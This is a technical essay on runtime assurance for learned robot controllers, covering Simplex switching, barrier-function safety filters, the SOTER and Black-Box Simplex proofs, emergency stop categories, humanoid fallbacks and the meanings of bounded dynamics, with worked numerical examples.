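# Limits of runtime assurance for learned robot controllers: bounded dynamics, timing and indirect contact

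## How runtime assurance works and what it promises

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands while a machine runs and overriding them when needed to keep it safe. Engineers use it when they cannot prove beforehand that the main controller is safe, whether that controller is a human pilot, complicated flight software or a neural network driving a robot. A simpler mechanism, which they can verify, sits between the controller and the motors. It passes most commands through unchanged and replaces only the unsafe ones.

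The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter is a well-documented example of runtime assurance. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio from another aircraft. Auto GCAS then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the student would otherwise have died in under four seconds.

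Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would fly if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted recovery would only just clear the ground, the system flies it, then returns control to the pilot. The calculation does not depend on why the aircraft is diving. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014.

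The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that took control needlessly. So in 1995 researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull out when they felt they had to, and concluded from the results that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. The protection is also conditional, because the system stays passive in some situations, such as when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

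### Why learned controllers are hard to verify

The unverified controller on the F-16 is a person, whereas on a robot it is a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. A prominent kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues ran two such policies on a real robot arm. The policies received images from two cameras and the arm's joint positions, and produced small displacements of the gripper.

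Policies of this kind often output a short sequence of motions at once, called an action chunk, which the robot executes before the next output arrives. On Huang and colleagues' arm, the policy ran 15 times a second on top of a low-level controller that ran 1,000 times a second. The robot's surroundings keep changing between policy outputs, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot reaches it.

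Testing alone is unlikely to establish that such a policy is safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated how much driving it would take to show that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver. Human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving, so the test would need on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even a billion hours without a failure would be weak evidence, because a system that fails on average once in N hours still has at least an e⁻² chance, about 14%, of running N hours without a failure (for large N the true figure is close to 37%). Testing would also have to start again after any change to the software, which is a problem for a policy that its makers keep retraining.

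The other route is proof, using verification tools that can show, for some networks, that every input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe this as an open problem, and it concerns only the network by itself. On a robot, the network runs in a closed loop, where its output moves the robot and the movement changes its next input. A verifier has to calculate repeatedly how a whole set of possible states changes under the network and the equations of motion, and any imprecision in its estimate at one step carries into the next. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

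Cameras make the proof even harder, because no formula gives the pixels a robot will see from a given position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that several research groups replace the camera with a surrogate model. The proof then holds for the surrogate, which must still be shown to resemble the camera.

Runtime assurance avoids the problem because its checking mechanism needs only the robot's current state and the command the controller proposes. The safety proof does not depend on how the controller chose that command, so replacing a small network with one a thousand times larger makes the proof no harder, and retraining does not invalidate it. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to raise confidence in a system, but they still want some grounds for trusting the main controller. That seems right for practical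 reasons alone, since if the mechanism keeps overriding the controller, the robot may be safe but get nothing done.

### Three parts and one control cycle

Runtime assurance combines the learned controller with a monitor and a fallback controller. The monitor is a trusted component that determines whether the robot may execute the learned controller's command. The fallback controller is a trusted controller or stored plan that takes over when the monitor rejects the command. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for machines that run on large pretrained models, because formal verification scales poorly to those models.

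On a wheeled robot, each cycle starts with sensors measuring where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is in its way. The learned controller then proposes a command, such as "accelerate". The monitor uses a model of the robot to compute the state this command would lead to by the next check, and works out whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe from there. If it could, the motors receive the proposed command. Otherwise, they receive the fallback's command, which is usually to brake. The cycle repeats after one decision period, the time between one check by the monitor and the next.

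The monitor lets a command through only if it leads to a state from which the fallback can keep the robot safe. If the robot starts in such a state, the fallback can always keep it safe, however bad the learned controller's proposals are.

### The car and the wall

Making this precise requires separating states that break no rule now from states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall, where the safety rule is that the car must not hit the wall. The constraint set contains all states that do not currently break this rule, so it includes every state in which the car is still short of the wall. A car two feet away at 100 miles an hour is therefore in the set, although it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds. Even braking hard at 8 m/s², it would need about 125 metres to stop.

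The safe set is the smaller set of states from which the available control can keep the safety rule satisfied forever. The car, braking at a rate $a$ from speed $v$, travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, so it is in the safe set when it is at least that far from the wall.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The car's constraint set is not forward invariant under any driver, because it includes the hopeless states. The safe set is forward invariant as long as something applies the brakes at its edge. The reachable set contains every state the system could be in after a given time, under any allowed command and disturbance. For the car two feet from the wall, every state reachable in a tenth of a second is on the far side of the wall.

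The safe set for a car on a straight line can be written as one formula, but engineers can rarely compute the whole safe set for a robot with many joints. They instead use a smaller set that they can prove forward invariant, so the monitor intervenes in some harmless situations.

### Switching between controllers

The Simplex architecture looks like the oldest design and is also the easiest to check. Its monitor switches outright between the learned controller and the fallback. A simulation set-up from Hobbs and colleagues illustrates the timing. If the set-up's units are read as metres and seconds, a car stands 1.75 m from a wall. The car's controller keeps demanding full acceleration of 1 m/s², its brakes can slow it at the same rate, and the monitor checks ten times a second.

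The monitor accepts the command thirteen times. After 1.3 seconds, the car is 0.905 m from the wall and moving at 1.3 m/s. Accelerating for another tenth of a second would leave it 0.77 m from the wall at 1.4 m/s, and it would then need 0.98 m to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command, the fallback controller brakes, and the car stops 6 cm short of the wall.

That outcome depends on the fallback keeping control until the car stops. If the monitor returns control as soon as its check passes again, the learned controller can accelerate again once the speed has dropped to 0.2 m/s, and the fallback must brake a tenth of a second later. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out actuators. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a weakness of switching. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*,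 attribute it to safety filters, the rival design, so whether a design chatters probably depends on its implementation. Jäger and colleagues criticize Simplex for limiting the learned controller to the proven region around the fallback. They enlarge that region by switching among several fallback controllers, and report that this kept mobile robots safe under deliberately injected faults and with a main controller trained by imitation.

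### Correcting as little as possible

A safety filter is a runtime-assurance mechanism that replaces an unsafe command or changes it as little as possible. The usual way to compute the smallest change relies on a control barrier function, written $h$: a function that is non-negative on the safe set and limits how fast a command may bring the system towards its edge. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

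$$\nabla h(x)^\top\,[\,f(x) + g(x)\,u\,] + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the robot, such as its position and speed. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state would change with no command, and $g(x)\,u$ is the change the command adds. The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ gives how $h$ responds to each part of the state, so the first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The designer picks the function $\alpha$, which must be zero at zero and strictly increasing. The condition therefore allows $h$ to fall quickly far inside the safe set, where $h$ is large, but not to fall at all at the edge, where $h$ is zero.

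For the car, with distance $d$ to the wall and brakes of 1 m/s², a suitable function is $h = 2d - v^2$. With the simple choice $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition becomes a cap on acceleration, $u \le -1 + h/(2v)$. Suppose the car moves at 1 m/s and the controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². At 1.75 m from the wall, the filter cuts this to 0.25 m/s². At 1 m it brakes gently at 0.5 m/s², and at 0.5 m it brakes fully. The filter intervenes earlier than Simplex, and the intervention builds up gradually. For this car, $h$ must include speed because a command to accelerate or brake has no immediate effect on distance.

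The filter picks the command that meets the condition and is closest to the one the learned controller proposed. Because $u$ enters the condition linearly, this is a small, standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve within the control cycle.

Huang and colleagues put such a filter behind their two VLA policies. They gave the arm two tasks, dropping a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, and placed an obstacle in the direct path every time. Without the filter, the ordinarily trained policies collided in every run. With it there were no collisions, but one policy's success at closing the drawer fell from 45% to 5%, because the corrections pushed the arm into positions that its training had hardly covered. Training on demonstrations that reached the goal by several routes brought success with the filter back up to as much as 90%. The policies trained this way still needed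 the filter, because without it only 35% to 80% of runs on the sponge task were collision-free.

In this experiment, the filter gets the obstacle's position from a neural network that detects objects in camera images, and it represents the robot only as an ellipsoid around the gripper. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover collisions with an obstacle the network missed, or collisions at other parts of the robot, such as the elbow.

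### Checking a way out before each step

In each cycle, a predictive filter simulates the proposed command for one step and then the fallback for several seconds. It accepts the command if the whole simulated path stays within the constraint set and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still. This avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Auto GCAS is a filter of this kind.

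The fallback does not have to find a new escape plan every cycle. When it fails to, the robot can follow the last plan that passed the check, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. The weakness is the prediction, which becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

Some filters for VLA policies use a cruder fallback. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adjusts each motion as little as possible and makes an emergency stop when no safe adjustment exists. Whether stopping is enough depends on how much room is left, which one can calculate.

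### A robot moving towards a person

Let a wheeled robot move at $v = 1.0$ m/s towards a person who is standing still. Its learned controller may accelerate at up to $a_c = 2$ m/s². The brakes give $a_b = 2$ m/s². The reaction time, the longest time from a hazard becoming detectable to the fallback acting on the robot, is $t = 0.1$ s. The distance the robot needs is

$$v\,t + \frac{a_c\,t^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a_c\,t)^2}{2\,a_b}.$$

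This is the safe following distance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived for cars, with the vehicle in front at a standstill.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $v\,t$ | distance covered at the initial speed before the brakes act | 0.10 m |
| $a_c\,t^2/2$ | extra distance if the controller accelerates during that time | 0.01 m |
| $(v + a_c\,t)^2/(2\,a_b)$ | braking distance from the speed then reached, 1.2 m/s | 0.36 m |
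| Total | | 0.47 m |

The required distance allows for the robot speeding up towards a person, because the learned controller is in charge until the fallback acts and nobody has proved anything about it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the same rule for cars, treats behaviour during the response time as arbitrary, and the worst case is full acceleration. If the controller could be trusted to hold its speed, 0.35 m would be enough. The other 0.12 m is needed because the controller is unverified, and nearly all of it comes from the higher speed at which braking begins.

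The required distance also grows quickly with speed, from 0.18 m at 0.5 m/s to 1.42 m at 2 m/s. A monitor built on the formula recomputes the distance at every check and triggers braking once the gap to the person is no larger than that.

For the robot at 1.0 m/s, runtime assurance promises that the robot will stop before it touches the person, whatever the policy outputs. This holds if the gap is at least 0.47 m when the hazard becomes detectable, the controller cannot accelerate harder than 2 m/s², the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the fallback acts within 0.1 s and the person stays still. Designers choose these numbers as well as measure them. More pessimistic values make the promise hold in more situations, but the robot then stops further from people and gets less done. If the values are too optimistic, so that the brakes are weaker or the reaction is later than assumed, a robot that begins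 its response at 0.47 m is already too close to stop in time.

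## The assumptions on which the safety proofs depend

Researchers have proved similar conditional guarantees for much broader classes of machine than the wheeled robot. Two of these proofs are short enough to follow in full, and doing so shows which step relies on each condition.

### SOTER and the two-period look-ahead

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot programming framework with a built-in Simplex switch. The programmer supplies an unverified controller, a fallback controller and a safety rule, and the compiler generates the monitor. The test case is a drone that patrols a city.

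The proof uses an outer region of states, $S$, which the system must never leave, and an inner region, $S_{\text{in}}$, where the monitor may hand control back to the unverified controller. The decision period is $\Delta$, and $R(s, t)$ is the set of all states the system could pass through within time $t$, starting from $s$, whatever commands it receives.

The monitor runs once every $\Delta$. If the unverified controller is in control and $R(s, 2\Delta)$ is not entirely inside $S$, the fallback takes over. If the fallback is in control and the state lies in $S_{\text{in}}$, the unverified controller regains control. Otherwise the current controller stays in control. The monitor does not use the proposed command, and its design assumes that the unverified controller might do anything the motors allow.

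The proof requires the following:

- The monitor runs every $\Delta$, and each controller runs at least once every $\Delta$.
- Both controllers write to the same outputs.
- Under the fallback, a system that starts in $S$ stays in $S$ for ever.
- From any state in $S_{\text{in}}$, no command can take the system out of $S$ within $2\Delta$.

The condition on the fallback makes $S$ forward invariant, so $S$ has to be a safe set and not merely the constraint set.

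Desai and colleagues prove an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Either the fallback is in charge and the state is in $S$, or the unverified controller is in charge and $R(s, \Delta)$ lies inside $S$. Each time the monitor runs, one of four things happens:

1. The fallback keeps control. The system stays in $S$ because $S$ is forward invariant under the fallback.
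2. The fallback hands over to the unverified controller. The state is then in $S_{\text{in}}$, so no command can take the system out of $S$ within $2\Delta$. The monitor runs again after $\Delta$, and at every moment until then at least one more period of safety remains.
3. The unverified controller keeps control. The monitor has just established that $R(s, 2\Delta)$ lies inside $S$, so again at least one period remains until the next check.
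4. The unverified controller loses control. Some command could now take the system out of $S$ within $2\Delta$, but the invariant held up to this moment, so no command can do so within $\Delta$. The fallback runs at least once in that time, finds the system still in $S$, and keeps it there.

The look-ahead has to be two periods long because two delays can follow one another. A danger may arise just after a check, so up to one period may pass before the monitor detects it, and up to another before the fallback next runs. For the robot that approaches a person at 1 m/s, $2\Delta$ takes the place of the reaction time. If $S$ contains the states with enough room to brake and the decision period is 50 ms, SOTER's check gives the same 0.47 m as before. A period of 100 ms would raise that distance to 0.73 m.

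Desai and colleagues also require the fallback to eventually bring the system into $S_{\text{in}}$ and keep it there for at least one period. None of the four cases uses this requirement. It only ensures that the unverified controller regains control, so that the system can work efficiently. With the unverified controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds on average to fly between four points, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between the two.

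The same proof covers hazards unrelated to position. For the drone's battery, $S$ is the set of states with some charge left, and the fallback is a planner that lands the drone. The monitor hands control to the planner when the worst possible drain during $2\Delta$ would leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height.

Desai and colleagues then ran the whole system in simulation for 104 hours, in which the drone flew about 1,500 km. The fallback took over and averted a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system had not run the fallback in time. If the 109 rescues don't include these crashes, as the paper's wording suggests, nearly a quarter of the emergencies ended in a crash. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that each controller runs once every $\Delta$,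 and the operating system did not guarantee when a program would run. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they left testing one to future work.

Other assumptions held only because the simulated city was simple. The obstacles didn't move, the drone had a map of them from the start, and there was no wind. Desai and colleagues also assumed that the software estimating the drone's state was accurate within known bounds.

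### Black-Box Simplex and the stored plan

A fallback that provably keeps the system in $S$ forever is the hardest of these requirements to supply. There is no direct method for building one for a machine with nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do not require such a fallback in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines that computers control). Their fallback is a stored plan that the monitor has checked while the system was running.

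Time advances in steps. From state $x_i$, command $u_i$ and disturbance $w_i$ lead to the next state

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i),$$

where $w_i$ may be anything in a known set $W$. A plan is a finite list of commands, and the system repeats the last one for ever. A plan is permanently safe from a given state if following it never breaks the safety rule, whichever disturbances from $W$ occur. For a ground robot, a permanently safe plan might brake to a standstill and then command zero speed.

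At each step:

1. The unverified main controller proposes one command.
2. A planner, also unverified, builds a plan that begins with that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the plan is permanently safe from the current state. If it is, the plan replaces the stored one. If it is not, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

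The proof is by induction on the step number. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at the current step. If the monitor accepts a new plan, that plan is also permanently safe, because a correct monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. If the monitor rejects the new plan, the system executes the next command of the old one. The rest of the old plan is permanently safe from whatever state the system reaches, because the definition covers every disturbance in $W$. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at every later step, provided that the initial plan was permanently safe.

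The last case depends on the model premise. If the real disturbance lies outside $W$, the system can reach a state that the monitor did not check, and the remaining plan may no longer be safe from there.

Neither the main controller nor the planner needs to be verified, because nothing they propose reaches the motors until the monitor has accepted a plan that contains it. The monitor rejects a bad planner's plans, and if either program hangs, a time limit expires and the system follows the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running both programs on separate hardware from the monitor, so that a crash cannot take down the monitor's computer.

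A monitor can be safe simply by rejecting everything, so a second theorem gives the conditions under which the main controller keeps full control. Each of the controller's commands must leave a permanently safe plan available, the planner must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every such plan.

In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and drive to the opposite side, staying at least 1.7 units apart. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately made both programs unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that each one runs. With seven robots, the planner once proposed paths that crossed, and the robots got out safely by following the stored plan. With twelve, the monitor switched to the stored plan ten times, every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. When the monitor allowed for sensor error or small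 disturbances, its prediction for seven robots took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

The monitor here accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance while it runs and the straight lines they coast along forever afterwards do not cross. This test is too weak for the theorem, which requires a monitor that accepts only permanently safe plans. For example, the monitor could accept a plan that leaves two robots on parallel lines 0.5 units apart, with the faster one several units behind. The faster robot would then pass too close to the slower one. The simulated robots did not end up like this, and the planner makes it unlikely by steering them outwards. Coasting forever also requires an unlimited, empty floor.

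The second case study uses a detailed model of the F-16, with aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The planner consists of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to require 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks were safe both with and without Black-Box Simplex, but without it the aircraft took much wider detours. Their closest pass was 5,342 feet, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex.

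With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft circled in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and the closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet, half a foot more than the required minimum. That margin was enough in the simulation because the monitor predicted the flight with the same equations that moved the aircraft. With real aircraft, a tiny prediction error would have broken the 1,500-foot rule, although aircraft that far apart are still far from colliding.

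The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the laptop simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, the speed falls to less than four times real time, so it could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If a check took longer than those two seconds, the aircraft would continue safely on the stored plan, but the main controller would have to give up control more often.

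### One list of premises

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves a third theorem of the same form, for small local electricity grids. Its monitor checks the proposed command before it takes effect, so it needs to predict only one period ahead. It predicts the value of a barrier function $h$ at the end of the period, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if any quantity could cross its operating limit within the period at the fastest rate the model allows. As written, the proof evaluates $h$ only at the end of the period, so strictly it also depends on $h$ not falling below zero and recovering before then.

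The machines and the mathematics differ, but the three proofs need much the same things to be true.

| Premise | Where the proofs use it | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system starts safe | The invariant at time zero; the first stored plan | How people switch the robot on |
| The model contains the real behaviour | Every reachable set and every predicted plan | The robot's mechanics and its surroundings |
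| State estimates are within a known error | The state from which each prediction begins | Sensors and perception software |
| Commands stay within known limits | The worst case in SOTER's look-ahead | The learned controller's output and the motors |
| Checks and switches happen on time | The gap between checks; the handover | Computers, networks and operating systems |
| The fallback stays safe | Every moment after the monitor refuses a command | The fallback, and the world it acts in |
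| The safety rule names the hazard | The definition of $S$ or of a permitted state | The designers' knowledge of what can go wrong |

Of these assumptions, only the limit on commands concerns the learned controller, and engineers can enforce it from outside the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe clamping functions that cut any command back to the permitted range. Black-Box Simplex hardly needs the limit, because its monitor checks the actual command. The motors must still carry out that command as the model predicts.

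The proofs also assume that the learned controller can affect the outcome only through outputs that the fallback can also control. If the controller shares a processor with the monitor and uses up the computing time, the monitor's check runs late. SOTER requires the controller and the fallback to write to the same outputs. If the controller can open the gripper but the fallback can only brake the wheels, this requirement is not met, and the proof does not cover what the gripper does.

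The other assumptions concern the world or the trusted parts of the system. A team that adopts runtime assurance can stop analysing its policy, but it has to study floors, brakes, sensors and schedulers instead. This is usually an improvement, because a brake is easier to test than a large neural network. The advantage is smaller when the trusted parts also contain neural networks. With Huang and colleagues' filter, for example, a team doesn't need to verify the network that chooses the motion, but it still has to verify the one that finds the obstacle.

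The assumption about the model is the broadest, because every prediction relies on it. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. The remedy is to add a set of disturbances to the model, like $W$, large enough to cover the difference.

Unlike the other premises, the premise about the safety rule cannot be confirmed by measuring the robot. A drone could obey the battery rule and still land on somebody's head. Similarly, a rule about the robot's own body does not cover a box that keeps sliding after the robot has stopped.

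### Stopping by cutting the power

Of all these premises, the one about the fallback looks easiest to satisfy, since most machines can simply stop. Machinery engineers distinguish three ways of stopping, which the standard IEC 60204-1 defines and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for the company's arms:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt under power and then removes the power.
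- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. One ABB robot controller uses category 1 by default and cuts the power after about a second, according to its manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, states that engineers may use categories 0 and 1 to shut a machine down when there is danger, but category 2 only to change its operating mode.

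Both permitted emergency stops therefore end with the power off. This is an excellent fallback for an arm bolted to the floor, because the brakes hold the joints and the bolts hold the base. In the terms of the proofs, the arm at rest is in a forward-invariant set even with no controller running, so neither a software fault nor a power cut can move it out of that set.

A walking robot has no safe unpowered state while it is upright. It balances by making continuous small corrections, which stop when it loses power. If the robot is modeled as a point mass on a stick 0.7 m long, its lean then doubles about every 0.19 seconds. A real robot falls sooner because its unpowered knees fold. An arm holding a load can have a milder form of this problem. Its brakes hold the arm in place, but a gripper that needs power to grip drops the load.

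### The feasibility study on a humanoid

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. A machine is fail-passive if losing power leaves it in a safe state, and established machinery standards assume this of the machines they cover. The researchers set out to find exactly where that assumption fails for a humanoid.

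In a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up a one-inch cube, walks with it and drops it. A conveyor fences off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through, guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated industrial controller sends a stop message over a wireless link with built-in error checks. Software on the robot's computer receives the message and commands the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standstill, but nothing in the cell cuts the robot's power.

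Established methods can estimate a failure rate for each part of this chain up to the point where the stop message leaves the industrial controller. Ding and colleagues compare the cell with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop. That design has an estimated $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours, which meets the highest of the five performance levels in the standard ISO 13849-1. Two heavy switches stop the machine by cutting the power, and they account for $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ of the total. In the humanoid's cell, a wireless link, an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing software replace the switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination, so there is none for the whole chain.

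Ding and colleagues also interrupted communication in four ways, such as disconnecting an antenna or switching off the wireless access point, and tested each three times. The robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the trials were independent, twelve successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22%. They left stopping distances at different speeds, the rate of false alarms and a calculation for the cell's own components to later work, and they do not claim certification for the complete system.

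They also explain why a humanoid's stop is harder to reason about than a car's. Braking a car harder shortens its stopping distance until the tyres slip, whereas halting a humanoid too abruptly can topple it. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when in the stride the message arrives. Once the robot is standing still, its balancing software has to keep working for as long as the stop lasts.

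Such a fallback could not be used in SOTER as it stands, because SOTER's proof requires a fallback that keeps the system in $S$ forever and this one is another unverified controller. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but say that a definite answer depends on whether and when the power goes off. While the robot is stationary with its power on, the stop fits the description of category 2, which wenglor rules out for emergencies.

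One way around this is to put the robot in a posture that needs less balancing. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Digit 5, a humanoid Agility Robotics presented in September 2026, watches for people and moves out of their way, stops or sits down. A seated robot has a shorter distance to fall. If it can also stay seated without power, it could complete a true category 1 stop, though sitting down still depends on active balance.

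ISO is preparing a standard for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard is still a committee draft and applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop.

### Checking the fallback while the robot runs

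A fallback only has to work from the robot's current state, and the monitor can check that it does as the robot moves. Black-Box Simplex runs this check at every step, and if the check fails, the robot still has the last plan that passed.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the G1 in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. They use a fixed fallback that brings the robot to a stable upright stance with its arms in a default position. For each state, they want to estimate how likely the fallback is to reach that stance without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit. Calculating this probability exactly is infeasible for a humanoid, and measuring it on real robots would wreck them. So they record states from a task, replay them in a simulator, trigger the fallback from each and note whether it succeeds. They then train a neural network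 on these results to predict in real time whether the fallback would succeed.

The task is again to pick up an object, walk and release it. When the researchers sampled states evenly along simulated runs, the fallback failed when started from about 28% of them. Most of the failures were collisions rather than falls. They happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, when its legs stood still and its upper body hit something on the way to its resting position. The fallback moves the arms without taking the surroundings into account, so an operator who pressed the emergency stop at such a moment would cause the collision.

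On five new runs with the real robot, the trained network detected 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but raised a false alarm in 30% of the states from which a stop would work. In simulation, when tuned for greater caution, it detected over 99% of the bad states and misjudged about 38% of the good ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, the second of the four safety integrity levels used in industry. The feasibility study, which shares three authors with this one, more cautiously describes the network's output as a probabilistic confidence, which does not by itself supply the failure rates that certification needs. The more cautious reading seems right, because accuracy over sampled states of one simulated task is not a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

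Checking online makes the safety proof depend less on the fallback premise and more on the others. The monitor needs an accurate state estimate, and the G1 in these experiments got its position from three external cameras. The monitor must also produce its answer before the state has changed much. The final posture must be one the robot can hold indefinitely, which for a standing humanoid requires balancing software that keeps working. The monitor must act while the robot can still stop, because a later warning is of little use without another way to reach safety. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected their network to the switching logic, and they suggest a second recovery controller for states from which the stop would fail.

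Above all, an online check needs an accurate model of the world. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one, and reply that traditional offline proofs do too. That is fair, but it means the monitor is as vulnerable to a wrong model as the older designs. Sun and colleagues measured this vulnerability by changing one physical property at a time in simulation. Different joint damping or motor settings made little difference. Higher friction between the feet and the floor raised the share of states from which the stop failed from 30.5% to 36.8%, because feet that would have slipped a little now gripped, and the robot tipped over them. The network recognised only 74.7% of these states, down from 88.8%. Together, these changes raised the share of all tested states that the network wrongly classified as safe from about 3.4% to about 9.3%.

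## Bounded dynamics: what is assumed and what happens when the bound is wrong

A model never matches the real robot exactly, so every safety proof relies on a dynamics bound, which is an assumed limit on how fast the state can change or on how far the real system can depart from its model. Engineers call a system with such a limit "bounded", but they use the word for four different conditions, and a robot can meet one without meeting the others.

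### Four meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean that commands have a limit, set by the motors or by a clamping function. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) put a safety filter on a mock spacecraft that turns on air bearings, while a person with a joystick tried to point its laser into a forbidden ring. They limited torque commands to 2 newton-metres about one axis and 0.5 about each of the other two.

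Bounded dynamics can also mean that the state itself changes at a limited rate. If a wheeled robot never exceeds 1.2 m/s, it moves at most 12 cm in a tenth of a second. Limiting the commands does not ensure this, because a robot with a weak motor can keep gaining speed as it rolls down a long ramp.

A third meaning concerns how sharply the equations of motion vary from one state to another. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which

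$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

for any two states $x$ and $y$. Suppose a robot's brakes always give between 1 and 2 m/s², but the value drops from 2 to 1 within a centimetre at the edge of a puddle. The range is narrow, yet the braking rate changes by 100 m/s² per metre there, so a measurement on the dry side is almost useless for predicting what happens a centimetre further on. The Lipschitz constant also limits how quickly a small error grows in a prediction. Two paths that start slightly apart are at most $e^{Lt}$ times as far apart after time $t$. If $L$ is 2 per second, that factor is 1.2 after a tenth of a second and about 400 after three seconds.

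Finally, the word can refer to a disturbance set, like the $W$ in Black-Box Simplex, which has to contain every push, slip and modelling error that the equations leave out. Abate and colleagues assumed disturbances of at most 0.02 newton-metres about each axis, 1/25 of their smallest command limit. They call a set of states robustly forward invariant if the system never leaves it under any disturbance in $W$. Engineers can only estimate $W$, because it depends on conditions such as the floor and the load.

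### From a disturbance bound to a safety margin

A robust filter accepts a command only if the safety condition holds under the worst disturbance in the set:

$$\min_{w \in W} \dot h(x, u, w) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

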